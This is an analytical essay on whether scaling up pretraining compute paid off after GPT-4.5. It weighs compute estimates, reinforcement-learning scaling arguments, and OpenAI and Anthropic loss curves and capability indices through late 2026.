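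OpenAI's loss figures and prices both fit the claim. None of its models predicted text better than GPT-4.5 until 2026. According to Willison, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a sixtieth and a fifteenth of GPT-4.5's prices. But both are better evidence of a smaller model than of a cheaper training run, because a company can use a lot of compute on a small model by training it on far more text.

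A rough calculation makes the claim plausible anyway. Suppose pretraining GPT-5 took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, and OpenAI used the same amount again for reinforcement learning, as xAI said it did for Grok 4. The total would be 10^26 FLOP, less than half the best estimate for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI counts only the final training run, and notes that OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 as a whole than on GPT-4.5, because it ran more experiments. Epoch also says it's unclear what to count if a larger model wrote some of a smaller one's training data. If GPT-5 learned from GPT-4.5's answers, part of GPT-4.5's compute could arguably belong in GPT-5's total.

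According to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time and the material to keep training the smaller model with reinforcement learning until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning needs large numbers of good problems, which people have to design and collect. OpenAI was also under pressure to release soon, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and many people had been expecting a GPT-5 since as early as November 2023.

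### Had pretraining stopped paying?

Andriy Burkov, who writes books on machine learning, drew a stronger conclusion in April 2025. In a passage quoted by Willison, he argued that GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 had shown that increasing a model's size "no longer provides benefits" without reasoning training.

The scores don't support this. The next table uses Epoch AI's public version of its Capabilities Index, which differs slightly from Anthropic's internal one.

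| Step | Change in training compute | Gain on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) to GPT-4.5 | 4 to 22 times as much | 7.4 points |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) to o1 | Probably less than 20 percent more | 12.5 points |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | About 80 percent more, nearly all reinforcement learning | 8.7 points |

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, so making the model bigger did help. But o1 gained more with a tiny fraction of the extra training compute. (It also had the advantage of thinking at length on every question.)

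A comparison with earlier models is even less favorable to Burkov's view. On the same index, GPT-4 scored 7.2 points more than GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points more than GPT-4. Scale doesn't account for all of the second gain, because OpenAI had two years to improve its post-training, and GPT-4o had already gained about four of those points. The older scores are also very uncertain, by roughly nine points either way for GPT-4. Still, the measured gain didn't shrink, which counts against the view that pretraining suddenly stopped improving models.

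Mark Chen of OpenAI took the opposite view on launch day, telling Big Technology that GPT-4.5 was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". He was promoting the model, but OpenAI's loss figures later supported his claim, at least roughly.

One report points to a problem in pretraining itself. According to The Decoder, The Information wrote in 2025 that some of OpenAI's changes to pretraining had worked on small models but not on larger ones, which would have made Orion worse than OpenAI had planned. But the report concerns only those changes, and OpenAI could still have gained the usual benefit of scale without them.

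The return on pretraining seems to have held up fairly well while reasoning training began to return much more. A company deciding where to put its next $100 million would make the same choice if the return on pretraining had fallen instead, but the difference matters a great deal for predicting what happens after the cheap gains from reasoning run out.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. It links the faster rise to reasoning models, but o1-preview came out five months later, in September. The fit uses too few leading models to date the change to within a few months, so the link is plausible but not firmly established.

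### The chips a bigger run would have needed

OpenAI also lacked the chips to go much further with pretraining in 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. He estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. He said that using about half of the company's chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible".

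His figure is on the low side. 200,000 H100s running at 33 percent of their usual peak speed would take almost six months to reach 10^27 FLOP. Finishing in three months would take about 390,000 chips, nearly four-fifths of OpenAI's total. With faster, less precise arithmetic, about 200,000 could finish in three months.

OpenAI was using its other chips too. Transformer cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44 percent of its compute to serve customers. That would be 220,000 chips, so a training run on 200,000 would have left only 80,000 for all the company's experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that in 2024 experiments used more of OpenAI's compute than serving customers and final training runs combined.

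Data center size was another difficulty. Transformer describes xAI's Colossus as probably the only single site big enough for such a run. Other companies would have had to split the work across several data centers, which would have been less efficient.

These numbers explain why OpenAI didn't train a model several times larger than GPT-4.5 in 2025, but not why it trained a smaller one. Repeating a run of GPT-4.5's size would have taken 100,000 H100s, a fifth of the chips OpenAI had, about 11 weeks. It could have done that, but evidently preferred to use the chips for something else.

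In You's view, the old pace was also impossible to keep up. Increasing training compute a hundredfold every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year. A hundredfold increase every three years still requires almost fivefold annual growth, which he considered ambitious but perhaps feasible. In late 2025 he didn't expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

### How far does reinforcement learning scale?

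The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the industry has replaced one expensive method with a worse one. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots o1's score on the AIME math competition against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used while answering. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord worked out that each axis covers about a hundredfold increase.

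Thinking 100 times longer raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, it would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to go from 20 to 80 percent through training alone. A later chart for o3 showed a similar rise, from 26 to 88 percent, over the same 10,000-fold increase.

One reason is that the model learns little from each attempt. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the upper limit for pretraining at about 16 bits of information per token. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit.

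To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord then combines his result with estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in thinking. The same hundredfold increase would then be worth a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. He calls this an educated guess.

We can use Ord's exchange rate to check how long reinforcement learning remains good value. If it starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute, a hundredfold increase makes the two equal. This doubles total compute and is worth about as much as increasing pretraining by a factor of 4.6, which is still an excellent return. The next hundredfold increase is worth another factor of 4.6, but it multiplies total compute by 50.

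Ord concluded in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning, but that it would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". After that, companies would have to rely mainly on letting models think for longer, which would add to the cost of every answer.

In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts much of this, including that more thinking often costs less than more training for problems a model can already solve. But it objects that Ord reads his slopes from a few points on charts without numbers, and that the slope depends on the training method. In one set of smaller experiments, a better method more than doubled the slope. OpenAI also had little reason to use its reinforcement learning compute efficiently while that compute was such a small part of the budget.

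Epoch AI also doubts that running costs will stay this high, because the price of a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost.

GPT-5's token savings can support either side. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 beat o3 with 50 to 80 percent fewer output tokens, which means o3 used two to five times as many. Ord expected a factor of about three if GPT-5 had received ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did, and better methods could have produced the same savings.

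Ord's argument is about what the companies could do next, so even if he is entirely right, it does little to weaken the explanation for GPT-4.5's reception. In February 2025 reinforcement learning was still cheap, and buyers compared GPT-4.5 with models that had already been improved by it.

### Waiting for reasoning to catch up

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, had already written in a post that Transformer quotes that pre-training "isn't dead" and was just waiting for reasoning "to catch up to log-linear returns".

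A log-linear return means that each equal gain in ability requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. In the Sequoia Capital interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, McGrew said that pretraining had always worked this way, so its diminishing returns were "baked in". Reasoning was new, and developers could still find easy improvements. The main difference he saw between o1-preview and o3 was that o3 could use tools while thinking. OpenAI already wanted this while training o1 but needed time to build it.

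McGrew also gave a reason that has more to do with time than money. A company can improve its reasoning training in about six months, but a much larger pretraining run needs a new data center, which takes years to build. Until then, he thought, the best use of pretraining was to try out better architectures, such as those that are cheaper to run or handle long texts better. That would explain why a company might keep pretraining new models without making them bigger.

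Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could scale up reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at 1 percent of the scale of pretraining would match it in eight months. If it started there in September 2024, it would reach parity in May 2025, two months before xAI announced that Grok 4 had done so. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close.

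The blogger tmychow gave two further reasons to expect larger base models to return. Reinforcement learning in one area can make a model worse in others, so a company with many kinds of customers has to pay for training in many areas, whereas pretraining improves all areas at once. A smarter base model may also need a shorter chain of thought, and at some point that saves more than the extra cost of running the larger model.

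McGrew's account is easy to believe because it doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake. But he published no figures to support it, and it is convenient for a former executive of a company that had bet on scale.

### A reasoning model built on GPT-4.5

The natural next step was to combine large-scale pretraining with reasoning training, as OpenAI had suggested at GPT-4.5's launch. In 2025 the AI Futures Project thought the most likely plan for GPT-5 was to add reasoning training to GPT-4.5 or to a new base model of similar size.

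OpenAI has never released or described a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5. Some outsiders wondered whether o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, was one. The AI Futures Project thought this less likely, partly because it would have taken so much compute in so little time. A commenter in *OpenAI releases GPT-4.5* saw a weak sign that GPT-4.5 was too new to be o3's base, because OpenAI had described programming contests from late 2023 as later than o3's training data, but GPT-4.5's cutoff of October 2023 removes that objection.

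The evidence is better for the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025. According to The Decoder, The Information reported that OpenAI built both o1 and o3 on GPT-4o. OpenAI's own loss figures support this, since o3's loss is almost the same as GPT-4o's. It is less certain what the December version was built on, because OpenAI confirmed to the organization behind the ARC-AGI puzzle test that it was a different model from the April release.

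OpenAI may have privately tried reasoning training on GPT-4.5. According to The Decoder's summary, as of June 2025 OpenAI considered none of its models in development good enough to call GPT-5. A disappointing reasoning version of GPT-4.5 could have been one of them, but there is no direct evidence of this.

The gains on Epoch AI's index allow a guess at how well such a model would have done. GPT-4.5 scored 137.2 without reasoning.

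| If reasoning training added as much as it did from | GPT-4.5 would have scored | An actual model with a similar score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 (8.7 points) | 145.9 | o3, 146.8 |
| GPT-4o to o1 (12.5 points) | 149.6 | GPT-5, 150.0 |
| GPT-4o to o3 (17.0 points) | 154.1 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 |

The top row may be the most realistic, because Grok 3 was the only other base model of about GPT-4.5's scale publicly known to have received reasoning training. The AI Futures Project gives one reason a larger model might gain less. If the quality of the problems and grading limits how far reinforcement learning can take any model, a larger one starts closer to that limit. However, tmychow points to experiments with open models in which reinforcement learning worked much better after more pretraining, and xAI may have been less good at reinforcement learning than OpenAI.

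Training such a model would also have been slow, because each round of reinforcement learning has to wait while the model writes its attempts. At GPT-4.5's launch-day speed, a thousand consecutive rounds of 10,000-token attempts would take two weeks, compared with about a day at GPT-4o's speed. Researchers also usually need many trial runs to find settings that work. OpenAI could have run the model faster in-house, but probably not ten times faster on the chips it had.

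If the middle row is right, OpenAI could have had a model as good as GPT-5 some months earlier. But at GPT-4.5's prices, customers would have paid $1.50 for every 10,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 10 cents on GPT-5.

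## Did larger pretraining pay off after GPT-4.5?

From November 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were much better than their predecessors, and Google and OpenAI credited pretraining with part of the gain. Unlike GPT-4.5, these models could reason at length before answering, so buyers no longer had to choose between a strong base model and a reasoning model.

A company can improve pretraining by using more compute, better methods or both. None of the three companies has published the training compute of its best models, so outsiders have had to infer what caused the improvement from prices, loss figures and a few remarks.

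### Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead the Gemini project, credited the model's improvement to better pretraining and post-training in a post on X. He said the team had delivered a "drastic jump" in pretraining, contrary to the popular belief that scaling was over. He also said that the difference between Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 was as big as any the team had seen, and that there were "no walls in sight".

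Vinyals was promoting a product and gave no loss figures. But Sutskever and OpenAI's Mark Chen both took Google's pretraining seriously.

Google said that Gemini 3 Pro was a mixture of experts but did not disclose its size or training compute. Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a small increase suggests that the model was not many times larger than its predecessor, although Google builds its own chips and can set prices as it likes. One outside guess, based on the hardware that companies had in 2024, is that pretraining took 8 to 15 times as much compute as GPT-4's.

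That would be about as much as GPT-4.5 used. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137.2 for GPT-4.5. Reasoning training accounts for a good part of the difference, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was already a reasoning model, so Google's latest jump can't have come from adding reasoning for the first time. Gemini 3 is therefore decent evidence that pretraining could still improve, but very little evidence that this required larger runs.

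### Spud

In March 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud and expected to have a "very strong model" within weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. OpenAI was shutting down its video app, Sora, partly to free up chips for Spud.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that Spud was "a new pretrain" containing "maybe two years worth of research". He also said he had spent most of the past 18 months on chips and training software so that OpenAI could scale up its big runs. By his account, then, the improvement came from both better methods and more engineering for scale, though he didn't say how large the run was.

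Many pretraining improvements reach customers only in a new base model, so two years of research can arrive all at once. If researchers find a better way to filter text in 2024 and a better network design in 2025, and the company trains its next major base model in 2026, users see both improvements on the same day. The jump can be large even if research progressed at a steady pace.

OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on April 23 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). Brockman called it a "faster, sharper thinker for fewer tokens" than GPT-5.4.

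However, GPT-5.5 did only about as well as GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's loss test, as the blog Don't Worry About the Vase noticed when OpenAI published the figures in November. After two years of research and a new base model, OpenAI had returned to roughly the predictive performance it reached in 2024.

GPT-4.5 was slow and expensive, and OpenAI never released a reasoning version of it. GPT-5.5 could reason, and OpenAI said it responded as quickly as GPT-5.4. If OpenAI used better methods to reach the same loss as GPT-4.5 with a model that was cheaper to run, it solved GPT-4.5's main problem without lowering the loss. But nobody outside OpenAI knows GPT-5.5's size, and newer chips could explain some of the speed.

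### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, was probably the clearest case since GPT-4.5 of a company selling a bigger model. A leaked draft of the announcement put it in a new tier, larger than Opus, and Anthropic charged five times as much for it as for Opus. Anthropic offered it only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

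Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes a test of whether progress had sped up. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its best models' scores on its internal capabilities index, one up to a chosen model and the other from that model onward. It did this with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the dividing point, and the later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one.

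The upper figure is weakly supported because it comes from splitting the data at Claude Opus 4.6, the model just before Mythos Preview, which leaves only two points for the later line. Anthropic also warned that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, with no significant help from the AI models then available. It acknowledged that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were secret. But Anthropic was addressing whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. Human research can include finding a more efficient training method or working out how to make a much bigger run succeed, so the attribution doesn't show how much of the jump came from compute.

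Nine days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. Comparing it with Mythos suggests that size mattered, because the two models came from the same company at almost the same time and the main known difference is that Mythos belonged to a larger and more expensive tier. For this reason, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found it hard not to see a jump at Mythos. The comparison isn't clean, because Anthropic may have built Opus 4.7 on an older base model that lacked some of the newer methods.

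### What sped up at Anthropic?

In November 2026, METR, which tests AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic's progress over the previous year. METR had seen some of the company's private data and, according to dprkay, was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by scaling its training compute faster than before.

METR's conclusion is compatible with compute having contributed a lot to Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had tripled its training compute every year, more compute would still have produced much of each year's improvement, but it wouldn't explain why the improvement became faster.

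According to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, METR attributed 80 percent of the speed-up to AI itself. Tadepalli thinks that this leaves out the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. In the model he borrows from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt,

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers get done but they have the same chips for experiments, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If the company also doubles those chips so that researchers can test the additional ideas, progress doubles. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reasons to add the chips, and that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half.

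His argument complicates the choice between compute and methods, because a company may have used a great many chips to find a better method. Counting only the final training run leaves out that compute and makes the method look like pure cleverness. The chips used to train GPT-4.5 could have run many small experiments instead.

Another possibility is that pretraining had little to do with it. A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running thread, tracks each company's progress on the public capabilities index separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's didn't change until late 2025, when it doubled. The blogger asks why we shouldn't conclude that Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

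The timing fits, since Anthropic's break came before Mythos Preview. But reasoning training doesn't explain why Mythos Preview was so far ahead of Opus 4.7, because Anthropic could have used the same training on both. METR also quoted an Anthropic researcher who favored an explanation other than AI, but METR had to redact that explanation, so the public doesn't know all the possible explanations.

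dprkay tried several ways of drawing the trend and found that a one-time jump at Mythos, followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one, fitted quite well. With the Mythos models left out, the other Claude models improved by about 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. dprkay's explanation is that they were catching up by learning from Mythos. If so, part of the return on the larger model went to cheaper ones.

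### OpenAI's loss in 2026

OpenAI's published loss figures are the best evidence on pretraining itself, because reasoning training has almost no effect on them. They measure how well each base model predicts held-out internal OpenAI code, and they cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, plus an internal model.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the figures for METR, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a breakpoint in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the later decline at four to ten times as fast, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

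The fitted line fell by about 0.12 between February and November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 had been 0.037. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which people remember as the great leap, was 0.073 in a year, less than half the 2026 rate. Raschka took the figures as confirmation from inside a closed lab that pretraining was not plateauing. He thought it had only been boring, while reasoning training got the attention.

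The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of whether more compute alone could have done this. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904, and its successors up to GPT-5.2 did little better. The formula implies a reducible loss for GPT-4o that depends on GPT-3.5's compute, which is unknown. The last column shows how much more compute than GPT-4o a model would need to lower the loss by another 0.117, which is nine months of progress at METR's rate.

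| GPT-3.5's compute (FLOP) | GPT-4o's reducible loss | Compute needed, relative to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 | 0.07 | No amount is enough |
| 1 × 10^24 | 0.11 | No amount is enough |
| 3 × 10^24 | 0.19 | About 400 times |

Training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so 400 times as much would be around 10^28 FLOP. That is far more than anyone has suggested OpenAI used in 2026, so compute alone is unlikely to be the explanation.

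Better methods act like extra compute, so they reduce the raw compute a model needs. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two and a half years after GPT-4o. At the fourfold annual improvement that Amodei and tmychow assume, the methods would be worth a factor of 32, and OpenAI would need only about 12 times GPT-4o's raw compute to make up the rest. A run of that size would use between 1.2 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the estimates for GPT-4.5.

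This works only in the bottom row. In the other two rows, OpenAI would have needed something that the formula leaves out, such as a larger share of code in the training text, which would lower the loss on code in particular. Raschka mentions the proportion of code as one of the dull details that future gains may come from. The result also depends on METR's main fit. If the loss fell only four times as fast as before, the bottom row would require about 15 times GPT-4o's compute, which a large run with no new methods could have reached.

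### A backlog or a faster pace?

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, criticized METR for leaving the most ordinary explanation out of its analysis. It has three parts:

1. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed whatever was wrong.
2. It put two years of normal human research into Spud, whose pretraining ended around the time the line bends.
3. It had built up far more computing power than its last base models used, so it could follow Spud with one or more larger runs in quick succession.

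gw thinks there were five or six months between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest pretraining runs usually take three or four months by outside estimates, so there was time for one more and perhaps for several that overlapped. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat".

Much of the earlier evidence supports gw's view, including Chen's account of rebuilding OpenAI's pretraining and The Information's report of changes that failed on large models. The calculation above also suggests that normal progress in methods plus a run of roughly GPT-4.5's size could have lowered the loss by the observed amount, even if research had not sped up.

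METR's later line is also steep in large part because the earlier one is so flat. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two fitted lines together fall by about 0.2 in four years and eight months, or 0.043 a year. If OpenAI had trained a new and larger base model every year, its loss might have fallen at about that rate throughout, with no noticeable bend.

Some details fit gw's account less well. Don't Worry About the Vase dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3, which came out before Spud, so OpenAI had begun to improve its base models a little earlier than in gw's account. More importantly, Spud only matched GPT-4.5. Most of the fall came afterward, with models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3 and Brockman called a "generational leap" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). If two years of saved-up research went into Spud,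 something else must explain the later drop, which gw attributes to the unused computing power.

That would make GPT-6 the real success for larger pretraining. But in the same period, AI was writing most of OpenAI's code and might have been speeding up the research. Either explanation would account for a steep fall in 2026. If the fall came from a backlog, the curve should flatten again within a year or so as the backlog runs out, whereas faster research should keep it steep. The internal model that METR left out of its fit has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the curve had not flattened by November.

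### Why the capability indices didn't bend

If OpenAI's base models were suddenly improving seven times as fast, its finished models should have improved faster too. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, a 0.028 drop in loss probably added about five points on an index like Epoch AI's. At that rate, the contribution from lower loss would have risen from 4 points a year to 28.

Techkoll reports that METR, in a research note published on December 5, 2026, found that neither its own index nor Epoch AI's shows a bend at the same time as the loss.

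The note, by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offers a possible explanation. A model's score depends on how well its base model predicts text and how well it uses additional output tokens, for example to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Neither index limits how much a model can write. A company can therefore raise its scores by improving the use of tokens, even if the base model predicts text no better. METR thinks OpenAI has relied on these two kinds of improvement in different proportions at different times.

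This explanation fits the years before 2026 well. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. For the explanation to hold in 2026 too, OpenAI's progress in using tokens must have slowed at about the time its pretraining sped up. This could happen if the company moved people and chips back to pretraining, or if the easiest improvements from reinforcement learning had already been made, as Ord had predicted. But it would be a convenient coincidence if the two changes canceled out.

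METR presents the idea only as a possibility, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Someone with access to the models could test it by scoring them all without reasoning. If the idea is right, the trend in those scores should change slope in early 2026.

Simpler explanations are possible. If OpenAI's models improved mainly at predicting code, an index that includes science, math and general knowledge would move less than the loss did. The indices may also be too imprecise at the top to show a bend after only nine months, because few benchmarks are hard enough.

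OpenAI made its base models much better at prediction in 2026, but by these measures its finished models kept improving at about the same rate as before. For buyers, that unchanged rate matters more than the fall in loss.

### Anthropic's loss curve

Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve on December 4, 2026, in response to OpenAI's. METR added a first reading of it to its November 24 article on OpenAI's loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, according to Techkoll. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. (The two companies used different test data, so one can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.)

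This supports gw's criticism. The curve bent more sharply for the company that had fallen behind on pretraining, as one would expect if it was catching up. If a general change had made pretraining improve faster everywhere, both curves should have bent sharply.

Kaplan added that large-scale reinforcement learning had brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss, the same pattern as at OpenAI.

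### Less than 10^26

In the same post, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high and that better algorithms had contributed more than additional compute to the growth in capabilities in recent years. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

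The 10^26 FLOP limit includes post-training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The best estimate for GPT-4.5 is 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so most of these Claude models took less than half as much compute. If Anthropic used half of the total for reinforcement learning, their pretraining took less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP, under a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4.5.

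Better methods can make up for using less compute. Suppose Anthropic pretrained one of these models with 10^26 FLOP, 18 months after GPT-4.5. If methods improve fourfold a year, Anthropic's would be eight times as efficient as those of 2024, and the run would be equivalent to one of 8 × 10^26 FLOP with the older methods. Its effective compute would be more than three times that of GPT-4.5, though its raw compute would be less than half.

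Outsiders had to revise their estimates. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Claude Opus 4 and its updates had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each one. By the rule of six, that comes to

6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

In a reply to backslashN, he lowered this to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

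If his new guess is right, his first was about four times too high. He had worked backward from prices, assuming that Anthropic used its chips very efficiently to serve customers. If serving was less efficient, a smaller model would explain the same price. Estimates of GPT-4.5's size and compute rest partly on similar reasoning, so they could also be too high, although the number of chips and Karpathy's statement provide some independent support.

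backslashN called the low figures really bad news for proposals to control AI by monitoring large training runs, since a group without a giant cluster might be able to train a dangerous model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require.

### What did Mythos use?

"Most" allows for exceptions, and the largest models are the obvious candidates. Nesov points out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with more than 10^26 FLOP for the Mythos models and for Fable, the general-release models of the same class. He thinks the statement probably applies to Opus 4.5 through 4.8, and possibly to Opus 5, but not to Opus 5.5.

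In the spring, Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic trained Mythos with around 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's total supply of chips. That would be four or five times the best estimate for GPT-4.5, and a run of that size would have come a year earlier than Josh You of Epoch AI had expected. Nesov now uses an estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5, only slightly more than GPT-4.5. Kaplan's remark that public estimates were typically too high supports the lower number, but he may have been thinking mainly of the Opus models.

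Measuring runs in FLOP adds to the confusion because the total doesn't show which precision a company used. Newer chips can do arithmetic at lower precision, which is about twice as fast on the older generations and more than four times as fast on Nvidia's Rubin chips, so two runs with the same total can differ greatly in cost.

A model's compute total also excludes the compute used to train its teacher. Nesov suspects that Anthropic may have continued pretraining Opus 4.8 on the outputs of a Mythos model. If so, part of the quality of a model officially below 10^26 FLOP comes from a run that may have been well above that threshold.

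### Larger than what?

Larger pretraining very probably paid off if the baseline is GPT-4, though the answer depends partly on which model is used for comparison. Gemini 3, GPT-6 and Mythos Preview all appear to have used several times as much compute as GPT-4 and were much better, but newer methods and reasoning training also helped.

The claim is much weaker when the comparison is with GPT-4.5. Nobody has shown that any model released by the end of 2026 used clearly more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 did. Mythos Preview is the most likely to have done so, and guesses for models of its class range from slightly more than GPT-4.5's total to almost five times as much. Many of the other leading models apparently used less. The record since February 2025 is therefore little evidence of what another tenfold increase in pretraining compute would achieve, because it isn't clear that any company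 has tried one.

Large models did begin to pay off commercially. Anthropic and OpenAI both sold their largest models to the general public in 2026, at a small fraction of GPT-4.5's price, and kept them on sale. Buyers evidently thought these models were worth more than the companies' cheaper ones. Faster hardware and reasoning training, both of which GPT-4.5 lacked, made this possible. The reasoning training let customers benefit from a better base model on difficult work.

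Raschka wished for a plot of OpenAI's loss against training FLOP. It would help, but it wouldn't fully separate the effect of compute from that of methods, because each newer model would also have been trained with newer methods. To separate them, a company would have to train models of several sizes with the same method, then repeat this with an older method. Companies routinely run such experiments on small models before a large run, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably know the answer at least approximately.

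The answer will also go out of date as pretraining methods improve. Nesov estimates that with the methods that became available in 2026, after Anthropic had trained Fable 5, the company could train an equally good model on about a third of the compute, or 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26.
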